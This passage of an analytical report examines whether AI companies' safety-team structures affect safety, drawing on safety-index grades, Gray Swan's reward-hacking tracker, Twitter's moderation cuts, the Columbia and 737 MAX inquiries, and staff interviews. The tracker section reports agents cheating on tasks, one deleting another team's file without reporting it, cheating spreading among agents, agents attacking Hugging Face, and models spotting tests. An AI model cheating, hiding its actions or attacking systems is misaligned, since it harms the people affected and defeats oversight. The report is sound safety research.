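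| Developer | Overall score (4.3 is the maximum) | Governance and accountability | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C- | C |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

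Companies with better governance grades tend to have better grades for current harms. Converted to numbers, the two sets of grades have a correlation of nearly 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Z.ai and Meta are exceptions, as Z.ai failed on governance but did better than Meta on current harms.

This supports the critics' claim less than it seems to. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth covers the company's structure and mandate, so the grade is little evidence of where a company places its safety teams or whom they report to. The current harms grade covers watermarking, user privacy and military use as well as four sets of safety benchmarks. The same experts graded both areas, so their opinion of a company in one may have influenced their grade in the other. A company that cares about safety is also likely to write a good whistleblowing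 policy and train its models carefully, without either causing the other. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautioned that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

Changes in grades over time are also hard to interpret. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, but the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, a month before OpenAI's reorganisation, so the new grade doesn't cover it. The institute had also added two indicators to the current harms area, for military use and the handling of major incidents, which could lower a company's grade even if the company had changed nothing. xAI fell from D to F. The reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, so the grade partly reflects xAI's structure and can't be independent evidence of that structure's effects.

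The expert reviewers clearly believe that structure matters. They advised OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and they advised Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer. But the Index did not test whether companies that follow such advice release safer models.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta organise their safety work differently, but all four have weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. This counts against structure as the main explanation, and something the companies share is a better one. Competition is the obvious candidate, since some of them made their promises depend on what rivals do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the finding as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments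 had put anything durable in its place.

### Cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker

The Index mostly grades companies, while the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, tests their models. One of its 17 benchmarks tests for reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which a tester asked an agent to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent failed because it deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

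Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 such scenarios, repeating each variant five times. A model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Developer | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
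| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

At first sight, the table supports the critics. xAI, which had two or three people on its AI safety team for most of 2025, has one of the worst models, and the seven best all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7 differ by 50.1 points.

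Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash are 54.8 points apart, and differences between companies cannot explain that gap because both models come from Google. Gemini 3.8 Flash is an extreme case, an earlier model from Google's cheaper line. Even without it, Google's Gemini 4 models range from 8.0% to 19.5%. That spread of 11.5 points is larger than the 7.2 points by which the best Google model trails the best OpenAI model.

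An older comparison found a similar spread inside OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. According to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*, OpenAI's o3 seemed better aligned than Claude Opus 4, but OpenAI's o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 tended to behave more worryingly than the two Claude models tested. All four OpenAI models were in use at the same time. Anthropic warned that the tests used simulated, high-stakes situations rather than ordinary use (VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*).

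This evidence doesn't rule out an effect of structure. Average safeguards can differ between companies even when models from the same company differ more. A company could also give its flagship model more of its safety team's time than a cheaper one, in which case the gap between two Google models would partly reflect how Google divides its staff. The tracker's results show that a company's name is a poor guide to any single model's safeguards. They also make it hard to attribute good safeguards to one particular structure, because OpenAI and Anthropic divide their safety work differently and both did well.

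OpenAI's low rate came four months after it put safety under an executive who also oversees research. The reorganisation did not make its next models cheat more, at least on this benchmark, but it would be hasty to credit it with the low rate. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July, which gave the company every reason to reduce cheating, whoever the safety staff reported to. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the two lowest rates, both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after such incidents, as Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*.

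The reorganisation cannot easily explain the attack itself either, since the first warning signs dated from May (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

The rates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon, because Gray Swan's margin of error for it runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

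Instructions also strongly affect how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks with three different sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under it. That drop of 24.5 points, produced by a few sentences, is larger than the gap between most of the models in the table. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks in July, and all five cheated.

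An agent that behaves well alone may behave badly in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate cheat and get away with it. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working in a large group, so a low rate of bad behaviour in single agents gives only limited reassurance that a similar attack won't happen again.

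Developers may also have trained their models to do well on this kind of test. Cotra thinks it is hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment benchmark reflects anything more than such training. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which stops models from memorising them, but a model may still detect that a scenario is a test.

The cheating table also covers only one behaviour. A company that chose its models by this table alone would miss that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. It would learn nothing about how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager at the end of a long conversation.

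Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, co-founded Gray Swan, which sells private evaluations to AI developers. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and follows a written conflict-of-interest policy. It publishes the results for every model, and there is no sign that it favoured OpenAI, but OpenAI's first place would be more credible if it came from a tester with no such ties.

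### Hate speech on Twitter after the staff cuts

Unlike the AI companies, social media provides a case of a large, sudden staff cut followed by measurements of what users saw. Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, on 27 October 2022, and eight days later the company dismissed about half its employees. In January 2024 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, published figures from the company showing that by May 2023 it had 30% fewer trust and safety staff worldwide and 80% fewer trust and safety engineers.

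*Antisemitism on Twitter Before and After Elon Musk's Acquisition* (Miller, Weir and colleagues, 2023) used text classifiers to find English posts that were plausibly antisemitic. The weekly average rose from 6,204 before Musk bought Twitter to 12,762 afterwards. *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) measured several kinds of hate speech from the start of 2022 to June 2023. The weekly rate was about 50% higher after the purchase than in the months before it and stayed high until at least May 2023, while likes on hateful posts doubled.

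Hickey and colleagues found that the rise in hate speech began just before Musk took over, so the staff cuts cannot have started it. They could not attribute the increase to any particular policy. Musk had promised looser rules, and people who wanted to post slurs may have felt welcome. In the first days after the takeover, 300 accounts produced more than 50,000 posts containing one slur, according to Yoel Roth, the company's head of trust and safety at the time. In late November, Musk also began to let banned users return. Each of these could have increased hate speech even without the staff cuts.

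The eSafety Commissioner's figures are better evidence about the staff cuts because they include response times, which measure the staff's work. The company took 20% longer to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75% longer to respond to reports of hateful direct messages. A staff shortage is a more natural explanation for slow responses than for a rise in hate speech, which a wave of trolls could cause. But more hateful posts also lead to more reports, so the cuts may not be the only cause of the delays.

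These results apply to some of a language model's safeguards. Trust and safety staff who investigate dangerous accounts do much the same job at OpenAI as their counterparts did at Twitter, and a company that dismissed most of them would probably respond to such accounts more slowly too. But Twitter's moderators dealt with what people wrote, whereas a chatbot keeps its trained refusals after the staff who trained it leave. A study like Hickey and colleagues' could therefore find no change in a chatbot for months and miss damage to the next version.

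### Columbia and the Boeing 737 MAX

Accident inquiries can show what researchers outside a company cannot, because investigators read the internal messages and question the people who wrote them.

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. NASA engineers asked three times for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that safety staff had attended the important meetings without challenging the conclusion that the foam was harmless. The safety staff's budget came largely from the programmes they were supposed to check.

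After the Challenger disaster of 1986, a commission had already called for an independent safety office. NASA set one up at its headquarters, but the office lacked direct authority over the shuttle programme's own safety staff. The Columbia board recommended giving the office that authority and separate funding, and creating a technical body with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board did not consider a safety office independent if someone else controlled its money, even if it had its own name and head.

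The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew. That is not enough to show that the reforms worked, because NASA had also flown 87 successful missions between Challenger and Columbia under the arrangements the board condemned.

Boeing's case is closer to that of embedded safety staff. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees carry out many of its checks. These employees formally worked for the FAA, but Boeing set their pay. In a 2016 survey published by a committee of the US House of Representatives (2020), 39% of the employees who answered had experienced what they saw as undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported it.

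Boeing then created a safety committee on its board and had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to business managers. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. The fault was in manufacturing rather than design approval, so it does not show that the new reporting lines failed at their purpose. In February an expert panel appointed by the FAA reported that Boeing's changes had left managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against the employees doing the checks, but that some remained, for example in decisions about salaries.

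Both inquiries support the worry that evaluators will hold back if their manager has a launch date to meet and decides on their promotion. They also suggest that changing who evaluators report to has little effect unless control over their funding and careers changes too. But investigators study programmes that had disasters and not those with equally dependent safety staff that never had an accident, so they cannot say how much the dependence raised the risk. They also know which warning turned out to be right, which makes it look clearer than it did at the time.

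### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

Interviews cover routine work as well as disasters. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in 19 organisations. Many said that nobody was clearly accountable for the work and that they were rewarded for goals that had little to do with it. Their employers often acted only after outside pressure, such as bad press.

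Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, asked 25 technology workers about their attempts to bring ethics into product development. The workers repeatedly described three obstacles: companies prioritised product launches, the benefits of ethics work were hard to express in the numbers used to judge performance, and teams were reorganised. Ethics staff rely on knowing whom to ask and on having their colleagues' trust, so they had to rebuild these relationships after each reorganisation.

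This suggests that a reorganisation could do harm even if every employee stays and someone takes over every task. For example, an evaluator who used to hear about a new feature over lunch might now not hear about it until the launch meeting, and a list of reassigned tasks would not show that change.

The interviews are good evidence that staff experience these obstacles, but weak evidence of how the obstacles affect products. Neither study tested a model before and after a reorganisation. People with complaints may have been more willing to talk, and interviewees may overestimate what their team would have prevented. Both studies also took place before most companies had a team for testing frontier models.

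### The data that would show an effect

AI companies already have, or could easily collect, the data to answer the question. An outside researcher would need three kinds.

Dated organisation charts that list each team's tasks would show whether anyone took over the work. They should also include the hours people spend on each task.

A log of safeguard changes would record each new filter threshold, prompt or rule, along with its date, reason and approver. A researcher could then see whether a safeguard loosened before or after a team lost its staff. Stelling and colleagues point out that without such logs, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment of a safety framework from a weaker commitment.

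Testing one fixed version of a model every week would show whether users were affected. Because the model stays the same, any lasting change in the results must come from the prompts, classifiers and settings around it. The researcher should keep the test questions secret, or the company could tune its filters to them.

The tests are more informative with a comparison group. Suppose a company breaks up the team behind its self-harm classifier in March but leaves its fraud team alone. Before March, the self-harm classifier catches 94% of the test messages and the fraud classifier catches 95%. Three months after the breakup, they catch 88% and 94%, drops of six percentage points and one. If both would otherwise have declined equally, breaking up the team lowered the self-harm classifier's detection rate by about five points.

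The tests would have to be large, because chance alone could easily produce a five-point difference with 100 messages in each, but almost never with 2,000. The researcher would also need to check the assumption that both classifiers would have declined equally without the reorganisation, for instance by comparing them over the six months before March. If slang about self-harm was changing faster than the language of fraud, the researcher would blame the reorganisation for a decline that would have happened anyway.

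If a reorganisation damages safety training, the damage appears only in later models, so testing a fixed model cannot detect it. A researcher would have to follow several generations of models at several companies, some that had reorganised and some that had not. There are fewer than a dozen frontier developers, so even complete records might leave the effect uncertain. The effect on filters and account enforcement should be much easier to measure, because a company changes them often and can test them every day.
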